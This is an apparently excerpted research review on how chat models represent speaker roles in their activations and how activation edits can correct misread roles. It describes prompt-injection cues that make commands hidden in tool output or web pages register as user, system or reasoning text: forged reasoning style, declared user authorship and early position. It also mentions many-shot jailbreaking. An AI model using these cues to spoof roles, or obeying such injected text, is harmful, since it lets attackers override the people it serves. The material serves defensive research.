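| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% |
| Five characteristic phrases replaced | 60% |
| Clipped, fragmentary sentences turned into normal prose | 42% |
| All of it reworded | 20% |

Sentence structure has the largest effect of any single feature, and one two-word phrase accounts for 14 points. Even a missing space can have an effect. In this model's template, reasoning starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a paragraph. Only the version without the space strongly raises CoTness. "Style" is an odd name for this cue, because the token is a by-product of the tag and the model has apparently learned to associate the two.

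CoTness is low at the start of a forgery and rises over the following tokens, so the model seems to accumulate evidence about who is speaking. Measuring only the first few tokens would underestimate the confusion.

Declaring that text in tool output comes from a user can make the model represent it as user text, much as a reasoning-like style can make it represent text as reasoning. In the experiment with 212 framings of one fixed command, 24% of the framings declared the text to be a user's, and all of the top 5% by Userness came from this group. The rest of the text around a command also matters. Across 100 web pages with a hidden command and forged reasoning, the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, a much weaker effect than the 76–88% for conversations wrapped entirely in tool tags. Unlike the wrapped conversations, real web pages surround the command with a lot of text that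 reads like a web page.

### Position outweighs the system tag

The main cue for system text is how early it appears. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed every tag, shuffled the turns and ran them through gpt-oss-20b. Text at the very start approached 100% Systemness even though it was ordinary chat, and Systemness fell almost steadily at later positions. When they inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100, its Systemness was about 5%, similar to that of the untagged text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, Systemness dropped quickly as the text went on.

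The probe can't have learned this from its own training data, because each web passage occupied the same positions in all five copies, so the model must have learned it. In real chats the system message nearly always comes first, so a model that treats early text as system text is seldom wrong, even if it ignores the tag. The effect may also partly explain why Userness was lower than expected in the gardening conversation, which opens with a user's question.

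The test covers one model and one system prompt, and Ye and colleagues caution that developers train models to handle system prompts in very different ways. The model's training data also probably contained few system prompts in the middle of a conversation. Still, the finding matters for anyone computing a direction from such data, because a difference of means between real system messages and real user messages would contain a large component for position.

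### Labels that come to work like tags

In 2024, researchers noticed that a model can work out who is speaking without the usual tags. They were studying why many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with many invented exchanges, works even when those exchanges use the wrong labels for the speakers.

Researchers computed a user-to-assistant vector from 1,000 conversations by subtracting the average state at the user tags from the average state at the assistant tags. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vector and the state at each label, at layer 27 of a 60-layer model. Over the first few exchanges, the states at "banana" moved toward the user side and those at "orange" toward the assistant side. The real tags showed little change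 over a conversation.

The inference is easier to see in a variation where the researchers deleted the first user message, so that the conversation opened with the assistant. The labels started on the wrong sides, presumably because the model treated the first speaker as the user, then switched to the correct sides as the conversation continued.

Nothing about a banana suggests a user, so the information must have come from the surrounding text. This result concerns the user–assistant pair directly, so it complements the later work on tool text. It is based on states measured at the labels themselves, whereas the role probes leave out the tags and use states at the words between them.

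### One feature or two?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single feature, "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate, rather than separate features for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". They qualify this substantially in a footnote, where they describe the two as the "same up to overlapping linear projections".

A probe measures a state only along its own direction. Suppose a state has two entries, a user tag adds (1, 0), a tool tag adds (−1, 0), and a user's style adds (2, 3). Neutral web text has no chat style, so a probe trained on it in both kinds of tags uses only the first entry. User-style text in tool tags has the state (−1, 0) + (2, 3) = (1, 3). The probe measures 1, the same as for neutral text in user tags, and classifies the text as a user's.

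Tag and style overlap here, but they are still two features, and the tag can be recovered. Subtracting two-thirds of the second entry from the first gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is the tool tag's contribution. The same text in user tags has the state (3, 3), and the same calculation gives 3 − 2 = 1. A second probe or a later layer of the model could do this.

If tags and style shared a single feature, style would add (2, 0). User-style text in tool tags would then have the state (1, 0), the same as neutral text in user tags, and neither a probe nor a later layer could use that state to tell them apart. The original probe gives the same reading in both cases.

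Even a small overlap can be enough for style to outweigh the tag. If the style effect is twenty times as long as the tag effect and lies at 84 degrees to it, its component along the tag's direction is still about twice the size of the tag effect. Style is likely to move a state much further than a tag does, since it involves vocabulary, grammar and content. Training also didn't teach the probe to ignore chat style, because the neutral web text it was trained on hardly varies in that style.

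There is good reason to think the overlap is not accidental. User style raises Userness, assistant style raises Assistantness and reasoning style raises CoTness, and the user and assistant results hold in four models. Accidental overlaps would produce mismatches. Declarations and position also move states toward the matching roles. Ye and colleagues rely on this convergence, which is strong evidence for a shared component of some kind. However, two features that nearly always occur together in training would also be expected to produce it.

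Other findings suggest that models represent much of style separately from role. In Mogford's comparison of forged and reworded reasoning, about 95% of the difference lay outside the probe's role axes, which is closer to the case of (2, 3) than to that of (2, 0). Researchers can also find information about authorship in a model's activations without contrasting role tags. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) had models summarise news articles and found that a linear classifier could use their activations to distinguish their own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. Greater predictability of a model's own text doesn't fully explain this result, since for one model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the human summaries were mostly more predictable.

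*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations for claiming or denying authorship. The chat model could distinguish its own text from human text in three of four datasets, but the base model could not. The ability therefore emerges with chat training, when a model's own text and the assistant tag start to appear together. Measuring the angle between an authorship direction and a tag direction in the same model would help show how closely the two are related.

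If a user pastes in one of the model's earlier answers and asks for a shorter version, the model has to represent both that the pasted words are in the assistant's style and that the user sent them in order to respond well. High Assistantness on the pasted text might therefore correctly reflect who wrote it. It would be an error only if the model also failed to represent who sent it.

The most helpful experiment would be to put user-style, assistant-style and tool-style text into every kind of tag, train a probe to identify the tag, and test it on new conversations. The probe could succeed only by ignoring style, so success would show that the tag is readable separately from style. Failure at every layer would make the single-feature account much stronger. Yu and colleagues did something similar for the difference between instructions and data, which stayed readable when they reversed its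 link with quotation marks.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) removes style from the training data in another way, by using conversations made of random tokens in turns of random length. The probe learns to distinguish tool messages from user and assistant messages. It reads all the layers together, so it could combine traces of the tag that are weak in any one layer. But random tokens, like web text, don't vary in chat style, so this training doesn't teach a probe to disregard style either.

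### What an overlap means for an edit

If style and tag share a direction, wholly or in part, an edit along that direction also changes how the model represents style. Suppose an experimenter moves the user-style text in tool tags two units toward the tool side, from (1, 3) to (−1, 3). The probe now classifies it correctly. But the first entry was the sum of −1 from the tag and +2 from the style, and the edit changes only that sum. A later layer that uses the first entry to judge style now gets no indication of a user's style from it, while the second entry still carries the full style signal. States like this have probably been rare in the model.

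This tradeoff may be acceptable for a command hidden in a web page, but it is less attractive when the request is about style. If the user with the pasted answer wants it to sound less robotic, an edit that pushes the whole message toward the user role could make the robotic style harder for the model to detect.

The overlap also means that if the model writes more casually after an edit to its activations at the tokens it is generating, this is weak evidence that its role has changed.

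The gap between tags on neutral text is also a poor guide to how large an edit should be. In the rough estimate for Qwen, the user and tool tags are about 1.7 apart in log-odds, and the style of user text adds another 2.2. An edit of 1.7 would move the average piece of user text in tool tags from 1.4 to −0.3, just across the boundary at zero, while unedited neutral text in tool tags would be at −0.8. More strongly user-like text would stay on the user side of the boundary.

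## How is a role component removed from, or added to, the residual stream?

The dot product of a state h with a role direction v of length one gives the state's *coordinate* along that direction, written x below. Most edits change only x, leaving the part of the state at right angles to v unchanged, and differ in the new value they give x.

| Edit | New state | Coordinate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
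| Norm-scaled steering | $h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert v$ | $x + \alpha \lVert h \rVert$ |
| Projection removal | $h - xv$ | 0 |
| Reset to a role's average | $h + (m - x)v$ | $m$ |
| Swap with another run | $h + (x_D - x)v$ | $x_D$ |
| Subtract the excess | $h - \lambda \max(0,\, x - m_0)\,v$ | unchanged if $x$ is below $m_0$, otherwise $m_0 - (\lambda - 1)(x - m_0)$ |
| Remove a role subspace | $h - QQ^{\top}h$ | 0 along every direction in the subspace |

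Here α and λ set the strength, and ‖h‖ is the length, or *norm*, of the state. The average coordinate is m for tokens with a chosen role and m₀ on harmless prompts, and x_D is the coordinate from the other run. The columns of Q are unit vectors, at right angles to each other, that span all the role directions.

### Where the coordinate should end up

Adding a vector, or steering, is the most popular of these edits, according to the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025). Jeong and colleagues use the norm-scaled form, in which α sets the length of the step as a fraction of the state's length. For example, the state (3, 1, 2) has a length of 3.74, so α = 0.3 gives a step of 1.12. Steering is suited to testing the effect of a stronger user signal.

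Projection removal tests which behaviours depend on the role signal, but zero may be an unusual value for a token's coordinate along v. If user tokens average 9 along v and assistant tokens average 5, setting this coordinate to zero puts every token well outside the range of either role. Later layers might respond to the unusual value instead of to the missing signal.

Resetting the coordinate to a role's average avoids this problem. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives a formula for refusals that carries over directly to roles. It removes the coordinate, puts back the average for one class, and then adds a chosen fraction of the gap between the classes:

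$$x' = m_{\text{assistant}} + \alpha\,(m_{\text{user}} - m_{\text{assistant}})$$

The token ends up at the assistant average of 5 when α = 0 and at the user average of 9 when α = 1, wherever it started.

An edit can also subtract more than the whole component. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) write removal as h − βxv, where β = 1 erases the component and β = 2 reflects it to the other side of zero. In the example, reflection sends 9 to −9 and 5 to −5, which doesn't turn either role into the other. Reflecting around the midpoint of 7 would swap the roles, but it couldn't convert one role while leaving the other unchanged.

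Replacing a coordinate with one from another run is a form of patching that tests cause and effect. Yu and colleagues replace the coordinate in a recipient run with that of a donor run, and as a control they replace everything except that coordinate. If only the first swap changes the model's choice, the choice is sensitive to that direction in particular. The new coordinate is a value the model has produced, although it may never have occurred alongside the rest of the recipient's state.

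Yu and colleagues also use the edit that subtracts an excess. It changes a token only if the token's coordinate is above the average for harmless prompts, so most ordinary text should change less than under steering. If the average is 5, a coordinate of 6 becomes 5 with λ = 1. With λ = 32, the highest strength they tested, it becomes −26, which is a strong push in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues use a similar but gentler edit on their persona axis, keeping the coordinate within a normal range.

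Removing a whole subspace erases several role distinctions at once. The experimenter first has to turn the role directions into perpendicular ones, because if two directions overlap, removing one and then the other puts back some of the first. Removing the subspace also erases anything else the model stores there.

### Least-squares erasure and what it guarantees

Removing the component along the difference of means is only one of many edits that give user and assistant states the same average. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new states. It allows any *affine* edit, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. For two roles, the result simplifies to

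$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where δ is the difference of means, μ is the average of all the states and Σ is their covariance matrix. Since w is the direction of the best linear classifier, LEACE measures the role along the classifier's direction and makes the change along the difference of means. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that plain projection removal is the special case for standardized data, where the average is zero and the entries have equal variance and no correlation. Real states are not like that.

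In the earlier example, where the second entry tracked formality, LEACE changes the activations less than plain removal does. The difference of means was (1, 0) and the classifier's direction was (1, −0.8). With the overall average at (0, 0) and equal amounts of user and assistant text, plain removal sets the first entry to zero. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second entry, the value predicted from formality alone. LEACE leaves a text at (0.8, 1) unchanged because its formality fully accounts for its high first entry. The average squared change is 1.25 for plain removal and 0.61 for LEACE.

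LEACE makes the average state the same for every role on the data used to fit it, which is equivalent to removing all covariance between the role and each entry of the state. On that data, a linear classifier therefore cannot achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the state and always predicts the overall proportions of the roles. This holds for any convex loss, including the one usually used to train a logistic probe.

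LEACE makes the average activations of user and assistant tokens equal, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still separate the roles better than chance as measured by AUROC, which depends on rankings. Suppose that after the edit a third of user tokens score 2 along some direction, the rest score −1, and every assistant token scores 0. Both averages are zero, but a user token ranks below an assistant token two times out of three, so the reversed score has an AUROC of 0.67. A non-linear calculation could do better, since only the assistant tokens score exactly zero. A transformer's layers contain non-linear steps, so later layers may still be able to recover a role that LEACE has erased.

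The guarantee also depends on the fitting data. An eraser fitted to ordinary chats also removes information about style and position that correlates linearly with role. An eraser fitted to identical passages in different role tags targets only the average effect of the tags, so a real user's style can still reveal who is speaking.

LEACE doesn't need a token's role label, but the software around a chat model has that label, and using it allows a smaller edit. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* covers this case. With equal numbers of user and assistant tokens, the edit subtracts half of δ from each user token's activation and adds half of δ to each assistant token's activation. In the formality example, the average squared change falls to 0.25. However, because the edit depends on the label, it can leave a non-linear trace of the role. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained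 from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It suspects the method is most useful on frozen models, which can't learn to use the trace.

Reversing the two signs moves the roles apart instead of together. The least-squares edit for turning one role into another is again a shift, by the difference between the two roles' average activations, as *Representation Surgery* (2024) shows.

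Shifting all of a role's tokens by the same amount preserves the spread within that role, whereas resetting them to a single value removes it. Suppose assistant tokens average 5 along the role direction, and one of them is at 9 because it sounds like a user's command. Shifting all assistant tokens down by 2 leaves that token at 7, still 4 above the average. Resetting gives it the same value as the rest. The reset is therefore the better correction for misread text, but it also discards any useful variation along the direction, such as how user-like the wording is.

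### Removing one role while adding another

An experimenter can find separate directions for the user and assistant roles by comparing each role with something else, such as tool output. These directions will often overlap, because user and assistant text are both conversation. Suppose a state is h = (3, 1, 2), the user direction is u = (1, 0, 0) and the assistant direction is a = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of u and a is 0.6. The state's user coordinate is 3, and its assistant coordinate is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

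Suppose the token really belongs to the assistant, and the goal is to set its user coordinate to zero while keeping its assistant coordinate at 2.6.

| Edit | New state | User coordinate | Assistant coordinate | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Remove u | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Remove u, then add 1.8 times a | (1.08, 2.44, 2) | 1.08 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
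| Remove only the part of u orthogonal to a | (1.56, 2.08, 2) | 1.56 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Meet both targets | (0, 3.25, 2) | 0 | 2.6 | 3.75 |

Removing the user direction u also removes most of the assistant coordinate. Adding enough of the assistant direction a to restore that coordinate brings back some of the user coordinate. Repeating the two steps would eventually work, because each round leaves 36% of the previous user coordinate, but solving for the edit directly is simpler.

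The edit in the fourth row leaves the assistant coordinate unchanged by removing only the state's component along the part of u orthogonal to a. That part is u − 0.6a = (0.64, −0.48, 0), or (0.8, −0.6, 0) when scaled to length one. The state's coordinate along this unit vector is 1.8, and subtracting that component gives (1.56, 2.08, 2). The user coordinate is still 1.56 because u and a overlap, so the assistant coordinate of 2.6 contributes 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56 to it.

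To meet both targets, the first entry has to be 0, and 0.8 times the second entry has to be 2.6, so the second entry is 3.25. In general, put the role directions side by side as the columns of a matrix R and write c for the list of target coordinates. The smallest change that meets them all is

$$h' = h + R\,(R^{\top}R)^{-1}(c - R^{\top}h)$$

In the example, the formula subtracts 4.69 times u and adds 2.81 times a. To also raise the assistant coordinate to 4, the experimenter only has to change the target, which gives (0, 5, 2).

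Meeting both targets requires a change of length 3.75, about as long as the original state. The required length grows as the two directions get closer together. If the dot product of u and a were 0.95 instead of 0.6, lowering the user coordinate by 3 without changing the assistant coordinate would require a change of length about 9.6. When both directions come from a single user–assistant difference, a is −u. Lowering the user coordinate then raises the assistant coordinate by the same amount, so the experimenter can't choose the two separately.

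*MidSteer* replaces one concept with another without labels at run time. It measures how much of the first concept a state contains and substitutes the corresponding amount of the second. Gaintseva and colleagues tested this in an image model by turning horses into motorcycles. Reflection also lowered the motorcycle score for requests that asked for motorcycles, from 70.7 to 52.9, whereas *MidSteer* left it at 70.7. This advantage applies to roles only if the data also contain text that is neither user nor assistant. If every token is one or the other, less user means more assistant, and the formula becomes a reflection that exchanges the two.

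### A procedure for each token

Since the software knows each token's true role, it can set different targets for different tokens:

```
R       = matrix whose columns are the role directions at layer L
ceiling = highest allowed coordinate for each wrong role,
          given the true role
level   = coordinate to set for the true role

for each forward pass:
    run layers 1 to L
    for each token t in this pass:
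        r    = true_role[t]            # from the chat software
        now  = transpose(R) * h[t]     # current coordinates
        goal = copy of now
        for each role s other than r:
            goal[s] = min(now[s], ceiling[r][s])
        goal[r] = level[r]
        h[t] = h[t] + R * inverse(transpose(R) * R) * (goal - now)
    run the remaining layers and choose the next token
```

In the worked example, the true role is assistant, the ceiling for user is 0, and the level for assistant is 2.6. The procedure therefore returns (0, 3.25, 2). With real data, a sensible ceiling would be the average user coordinate of genuine assistant tokens, which may not be zero.

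The inverse exists only if the directions are independent. Since five roles have only four independent differences, the experimenter may have to drop one direction or work with differences between roles.

The software also has to assign a role to the tags. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the state at the last token of the assistant tag, and an edit that skipped the tags would leave that state unedited. It seems reasonable to count an opening tag as part of the role it opens.

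### One layer or every layer

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a later layer can write back a component the experimenter removed. If the experimenter zeroes the user coordinate at layer 20, layer 21 could compute the role again from the style of the text and add a new user component.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removes a direction at every layer for this reason. The direction, found at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B, distinguishes prompts that the model responds to with a clarifying question from those it answers, and is unrelated to chat roles. Projecting it out at all 80 layers cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 on another. The experiment didn't include a single-layer removal for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much later layers would have written back.

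Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 clarifying questions. It still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, so the random edit did affect the model but hardly affected how often it asked clarifying questions. Any removal of a role direction needs a control like this, though this one isn't perfectly matched. The states have 8,192 entries and a median length of about 12 at layer 40, so a typical coordinate along a random direction is about 0.13. The states may well have a larger coordinate along the fitted direction, which would make removing it a larger edit. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction along which the states vary as much as along the fitted one.

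If the role lies along different directions at different layers, removing one fixed direction everywhere may miss the role and delete something else. The *LEACE* paper instead fits a separate eraser for each layer, using states that the erasers at earlier layers have already changed, because an eraser fitted to unaltered states wouldn't match the altered ones it is applied to.

Steering at many layers carries a different risk because additions accumulate, whereas removing the same component twice in a row has the same effect as removing it once. If ten layers each add a step of 1, the stream can end up about 10 further along the direction. Resetting the coordinate along the direction at each layer avoids this build-up.

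Gaintseva and colleagues note that an affine edit can go directly into the model's weight matrices, so it adds no computation at run time. This works for erasing a role from all tokens but not for the per-token procedure, because the same weights process every token.

### Prompt tokens, generated tokens and the cache

How long an edit lasts, whether it targets the role read or the role written, depends on the *key–value cache*, the model's store of earlier tokens. At each layer, an attention head computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how much attention later tokens give that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how the model fills the cache for the whole prompt in one pass and then appends the keys and values of each token it generates.

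An edit to the residual stream after layer 20 changes the keys and values that layers 21 and above compute at that token. The model caches these, so a single edit made while it reads the prompt affects every later token. The cached keys and values for layers 1 to 20 don't change, so later tokens can still get the edited token's original role information through those layers. This is a reason to edit at an earlier layer, if the role can already be read from the activations there.

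Switching off the edit partway through a conversation doesn't undo it, because the altered entries are still in the cache. To replace them, the software would have to process the text again without the edit. If the software saves the cache for a standard system prompt and reuses it across conversations, it can't use a cache made with the edit in place of one made without it, or the reverse.

At generated tokens, the experimenter has to apply the edit again for each new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, warn that such edits spread up through the layers and forward through the text, so small changes can compound into oversteering. They propose changing the cache directly, once, after the model has read the prompt:

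$$K' = K + c_K S_K, \qquad V' = V + c_V S_V$$

K and V are the stored key and value at one token, S_K and S_V are differences of means computed from keys and values, and the two coefficients set the strength of the edit. The stored entries don't pass through any further layers, so the experimenter can edit all layers without the changes accumulating across them. Belitsky and colleagues used this method to encourage step-by-step reasoning in small models. For roles, the software could in principle edit the cached entries of user text and tool text differently.

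Papers differ on whether to edit the keys. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) changes only the values because many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A key vector computed at position 50 would point the wrong way at position 900. Belitsky and colleagues edit both keys and values at the final token of the prompt, where they also computed their vectors. An edit to the residual stream avoids the problem, since the model computes and rotates the key afterwards.

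### Choosing the strength

A step of 5 could be tiny in one model and overwhelming in another, so researchers usually size the step relative to the length of the state. Jeong and colleagues scale it to each token's own state, and Lu and colleagues scale it to the average length at the layer. The two methods differ when lengths vary a lot, because a token with an unusually long state gets a proportionally long step under Jeong and colleagues' method but an ordinary one under Lu and colleagues'.

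The added vector's length relative to the state's matters because the model rescales each state before a layer processes it, so a long added vector shrinks everything else in the state. A vector at right angles to the state and 0.3 times as long leaves the original content at about 96% of its size after rescaling, while a perpendicular vector as long as the state leaves it at about 71%.

Jeong and colleagues kept the steering strength at or below 0.3 because stronger steering degraded the simulator's behaviour. Jalal-Kamali added steps of length up to 12 at layer 40, where the median length of the states is roughly 12, and the replies stayed fluent. The safe range evidently depends on the model, layer and direction, so each new role direction needs its own trials.

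The gap between the roles is a more informative unit for steering strength than the state's length. If the user and assistant averages differ by only 5% of a typical state's length, steering at α = 0.3 moves a token by six times that gap, far beyond an ordinary user token. Scaling the direction to length one discards the size of the gap, but the experimenter can recover it by measuring each role's average coordinate along the direction before choosing α.

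The number of edited layers also affects the strength of the edit, and *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* mainly adjusts that number instead of the coefficient.

Yu and colleagues tested the edit that subtracts an excess at several strengths, using commands hidden in tool output. Without an edit, Qwen-2.5-7B obeyed 46% of the commands. Strengths of 4, 16 and 32 lowered this to 38%, 36% and 26%, respectively, while accuracy on harmless tasks stayed at 100%. A strength of 1 would already return the coordinate to its harmless average, so the largest drop may not come from restoring a normal reading. The edit could be pushing the model away from obeying, or the overshoot could be compensating for later layers that write the signal back. Measuring the coordinate again at those layers would help distinguish these explanations.

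## What happens when a model is steered from the assistant role toward the user role?

Steering a chat model toward the user role makes it write shorter, plainer requests and give up on conversations sooner. Jeong and colleagues found both effects in Qwen 3.5 9B, using the user-minus-assistant vector they extracted from its reflections on 720 dialogues. There is less evidence that the model changes role rather than adopting a typical user's manner.

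### Why a simulated user sounds like an assistant

Simulated users tend to state everything up front and rarely give up, so an assistant gets credit for succeeding in conversations that a real person would have abandoned.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trace the problem to chat training, which rewards thorough, well-organised text without ambiguity or mistakes. Real users seldom write like that, and the researchers found that better assistants were worse at simulating them. They trained models to predict the user's turns instead of the assistant's, which worked better when they started from a base model than from a chat model. When their 8-billion-parameter user model replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

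Training that simulator took 227 hours on four graphics processors. A steering vector would require far less compute if the chat model already has a usable user direction.

### Shorter and plainer requests

Jeong and colleagues gave Qwen 100 everyday goals and asked it to write a request to an assistant for each one, without telling it to sound like a user. They added the vector to one layer at a time, from 1 to 31, scaled to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 times the length of the state. GPT 5 Mini scored each request from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and "information pacing", which is high when a message leaves details for later.

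Averaged over all layers, the score rose from 1.51 without steering to 2.01 at the highest strength. The effect was much larger at layers 11 to 13, where the steered requests scored higher than those from an unsteered model asked to write like a real human user.

| Steering at layer 11 | Brevity | Informality | Pacing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward user, α = 0.3 | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
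| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Toward assistant, α = 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

One of the goals was to assemble flat-pack furniture. The model writes a greeting, a mention of needing help with the furniture and a request for guidance when it is steered toward the user role. It writes a long paragraph when it is steered toward the assistant role, requesting that the helper lay out the parts and check them against the diagram, go through the joints one by one and finish with advice on tightening the fasteners.

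Both texts are requests. Even when steered toward the assistant role, the model doesn't explain how to build the furniture, because it was prompted to write a request. The steering changes how the request reads, which is all the score measures.

The 3.76 may also be a little high, since repeat runs gave about 3.4. Most of the difference seems to come from informality. Thirty people rated 200 of the requests, and their average score rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at α = 0.3, so human readers can see the overall change. On the same requests, the judge model gave the steered messages 4.18 for brevity and 4.50 for pacing, but only 1.50 for informality, compared with 3.32 from the human raters. The model's scores agreed well with the human ratings on brevity and pacing, but much less on informality.

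The vector also raised the score on goals from two outside collections, from 1.47 to 2.85 on MultiWOZ, a set of task-oriented dialogues, and from 2.55 to 3.53 on health questions. Informality increased least in both collections.

The steered messages are short partly because they copy the goal. At layer 11 and α = 0.1, about 30% of a message matched the goal's wording in order, and at α = 0.3, 63% did. Naous and colleagues treat low overlap with the goal as a sign of realism, because real users' words match such goals very little. By that standard, the steered messages become less realistic as their user-likeness score goes up, though a person who wants help with furniture may well just say so.

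Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.3 8B also became more user-like, but at α = 0.3 both sometimes produced repeated words and meaningless tokens.

### Leaving sooner, but not at the right moment

Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 real eight-turn conversations, turn by turn. After each assistant reply, the model had to choose, as the user, whether to continue or leave. It answered with one letter, A or B, so writing style can't directly explain a change in its answers. They ran each conversation twice, with the options swapped the second time.

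| Strength | Conversations the model left | Exact turn correct | Average error in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 4.4% | 4.14 |
| 0.1 | 52.2% | 5.4% | 3.94 |
| 0.2 | 55.8% | 5.9% | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 66.8% | 4.4% | 4.28 |

The real users all stopped at turn eight, so any exit before then was too early. At every steering strength, about nine in ten of the model's exits came too early. At α = 0.3, the model left after the first turn in about 15% of conversations.

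The steered model is more likely to leave conversations in general, and it distinguishes less between good and bad service than it did before. Exits rose from 52% to 69% in conversations where the assistant had failed, and from 27% to 56% in conversations that ended normally because the user had got what they came for. The paper presents disengagement as a reaction to an assistant's failures, but if steering had made the model less tolerant of bad answers, exits should have risen most in the conversations where the assistant had failed.

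The rise in the exit rate from 48.4% to 66.8% calls for some caution because noisier answers could produce it. If the chance of leaving were the same at all eight turns, it would only have to rise from about 8% to about 13% per turn. The test did not include steering with a random vector of the same length, which would check whether noise explains the rise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the exit rate rose from 15% to 53%, while the average error grew from 3.9 to 5.8 turns.

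### Playing a confused student

SimulatorArena is a benchmark that compares simulated users with records of real ones. Jeong and colleagues used its maths-tutoring task, in which the simulator plays a struggling student, a hard role for a model trained to give correct answers. A judge rated how similar each conversation was to the real student's on a scale from 1 to 5.

When the model had no information about the individual student, steering at α = 0.3 raised overall similarity from 2.61 to 2.73. The gain came from writing style, which rose from 2.10 to 2.33, while similarity in how the student works through the problem stayed at 3.13. An unsteered model scored 3.50 when its prompt asked it to think before replying and included the student's profile and real message length. Describing the particular student evidently improves similarity much more than steering toward the user role in general.

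The flat score for interaction hides some large changes in behaviour:

| Share of messages containing | Real students | Unsteered | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Without steering, the simulated student almost never misunderstands anything. Steering largely corrects this, but it also makes the student express far too much doubt and make more than twice as many mistakes as real students do.

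The paper reports that steering exaggerates the instructed behaviour by 17.9 percentage points on average relative to real users, which matches the average gap between the last column and the first, apart from rounding. This figure overstates the harm done by steering, because the same average was already about 7 points in the unsteered model and half of the 17.9 comes from questions, which steering slightly reduced. Shortfalls also cancel excesses in this average. If we ignore the direction of each gap, the average error rises only from about 16 points to 19.

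### Losing the individual user

Steering did more damage when the prompt described a specific person. With a profile of the student's writing style, overall similarity fell steadily from 3.49 without steering to 3.20 at α = 0.3. With a profile of how the student interacts, it rose slightly from 3.19 to 3.24 at α = 0.1, then fell to 2.97.

To see what steering lost, Jeong and colleagues had a judge rank four versions of each conversation, one at each steering strength, by how clearly they showed each trait in the simulated user's profile. The unsteered version ranked first most often, in about a third of the comparisons, and the version at α = 0.3 ranked last in 38% to 39% of them. Steering makes the same change to the activations for every simulated user, so the users become more alike.

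The researchers also measured an unsteered simulator's user-role activation, or how far its words extended along the vector, in long conversations based on RealUserSim, a collection of user dialogues. This activation fell over successive turns, whether the prompt gave only the goal or added demographics, a linguistic profile or both. The simulator is plausibly slipping back toward the assistant role. But real users' messages may also change over a long conversation, and measuring them at the same turns would show how much of the decline is specific to simulators.

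The prompts had smaller effects. Activation averaged −1.69 with only the goal and −1.80 with a linguistic profile. The paper's example profile specifies full punctuation, numbered lists and a polite, formal tone. Someone who writes that way is no less a user, but scores lower on the vector.

### Being the user and being less like the assistant

A user who writes formally can sound like an assistant, while a chatbot that talks like a pirate has the assistant role without sounding like one. Moving a model away from its usual manner could therefore give it a different character or shift it into the user role.

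Jeong and colleagues compared their user vector with several assistant-like traits, and accommodating, rational and cooperative had the most negative cosine similarities. The similarities were mostly negative but modest in size, whereas some should be close to −1 if the user vector were just the assistant's manner in reverse. A trait with a cosine of −0.3, for example, would account for only 9% of the vector's squared length, although several traits together could account for more.

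The consistent signs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because traits such as helpful, cooperative and accommodating overlap. A few traits, including deferential and patient, lean toward the user. The result for patient is surprising, because steering toward the user makes the model quicker to leave.

Lu and colleagues compute the Assistant Axis by taking the model's average activation when it answers as itself and subtracting its average activation when it plays other characters. The model answers the same questions in both cases, always replying to a user. Neither average includes activations from the model writing the user's turn, so steering along the axis can't be expected to make the model write as the user.

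In one steering example, Qwen 3 32B was told in the prompt that it was an economist and was asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. At higher steering strengths, the models often drifted into mystical or theatrical prose but still answered the question.

The researchers mainly use the axis to hold a model in its normal character, with an edit called *activation capping*. Despite the name, it sets a floor:

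$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

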